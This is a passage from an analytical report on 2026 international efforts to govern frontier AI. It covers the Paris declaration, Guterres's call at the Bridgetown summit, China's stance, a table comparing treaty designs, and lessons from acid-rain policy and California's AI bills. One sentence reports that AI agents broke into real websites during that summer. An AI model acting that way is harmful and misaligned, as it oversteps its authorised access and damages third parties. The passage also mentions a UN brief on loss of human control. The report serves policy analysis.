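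On 10 November, the Dutch list had nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The US Treasury Secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). However, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he agreed with everything in the declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

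Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked there for a framework with independent oversight "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. But he described the summit's own call as one for states "to begin discussions" on such a framework, dpa-AFX reported. Governments could do that without agreeing on anything.

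Guterres did not say whether the overseers could demand information or impose penalties. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and local testing, without assuming a single model for every country. This approach fits a framework treaty best. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that much of the summit concerned inequality between countries, and that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips.

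China has expressed more openness to a global institution than Trump has. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN on an international body to govern AI and called for testing and assessment based on levels of risk. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later President Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

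The 2023 initiative also stresses national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". China would therefore probably oppose certification by a Western-led club that withheld chips, though it might accept a UN body in which it had a lot of influence. China also risks little by supporting an institution in principle while the United States is certain to reject it.

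| Design | September appeal | United States | Paris Call | Bridgetown | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty | Compatible | Rejects global control | Compatible | Closest fit | Probably open, through the UN |
| Capability trigger | Yes, to convene states | Only under American law | Yes, under national law | Possible | Supports testing by level of risk |
| Certification with trade limits | Not mentioned | Would probably refuse | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opposes exclusive groups |
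| Conditional market access | Not mentioned | Likely to retaliate | Macron's idea, but not in the text | Macron raised it | Says foreign providers should obey local law |
| Treaty limiting frontier AI | Would allow verification, but sets no limit | Rejects it | No limit | No limit | Has not proposed one |

These interpretations are based on short and often vague texts, and governments may accept more or less in a negotiation than they suggest. But a capability trigger in national law conflicts with none of the positions, and none of the governments clearly supported a treaty limiting frontier AI.

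### Research as a route to rules or a reason to wait

In 1979, European and North American states signed a convention on cross-border air pollution that set no emission limits but supported a shared monitoring network. West Germany had resisted limits but changed its position in 1982, after scientists reported widespread damage to its forests. In 1985, a group of countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%.

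Britain and the United States did not sign. The Reagan administration argued that acid rain needed more study, and a ten-year federal assessment cost roughly half a billion dollars. In 1990, before the assessment's final report came out, Congress required large cuts in emissions. Although there had been enough research during that decade, opponents of regulation could always point to the next report as a reason to wait.

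California did something similar with AI, but faster. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. One of his objections was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and he asked academics to study the question. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to be transparent. The study delayed binding rules by a year but may also have helped the state pass some.

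Events in 2026 offer some evidence that knowledge builds support for binding authority. In June, Anthropic published internal evidence that AI was speeding up the development of new models. OpenAI then called for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when needed, Gizmodo reported. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later asked the US government to support international tools for pacing such research, though they did not ask for a pause.

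The UN Panel released a brief on loss of human control on the same day as the September appeal, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the two together. At that session of the General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Panel cannot take much credit for the increase, because people had also seen agents break into real websites that summer. The appeal mentions such incidents before it mentions scientists.

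Greater concern has not yet produced binding international rules. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. When the Bridgetown summit met five weeks before that deadline, governments were still talking about starting discussions. Trump dismissed the warnings by comparing them to those about climate change, rather than asking for more research before acting. Scientists overwhelmingly agree on climate change, so a stronger consensus on AI might not move him either.

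The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards were unfinished. Rules are easy to delay when they take effect only after experts finish their work. Finke's order makes delay harder because the limits would already apply while scientists worked out when to relax them. Guterres attached no such default to his one-year request, so nothing happens if governments miss the deadline. He leaves office at the end of December.
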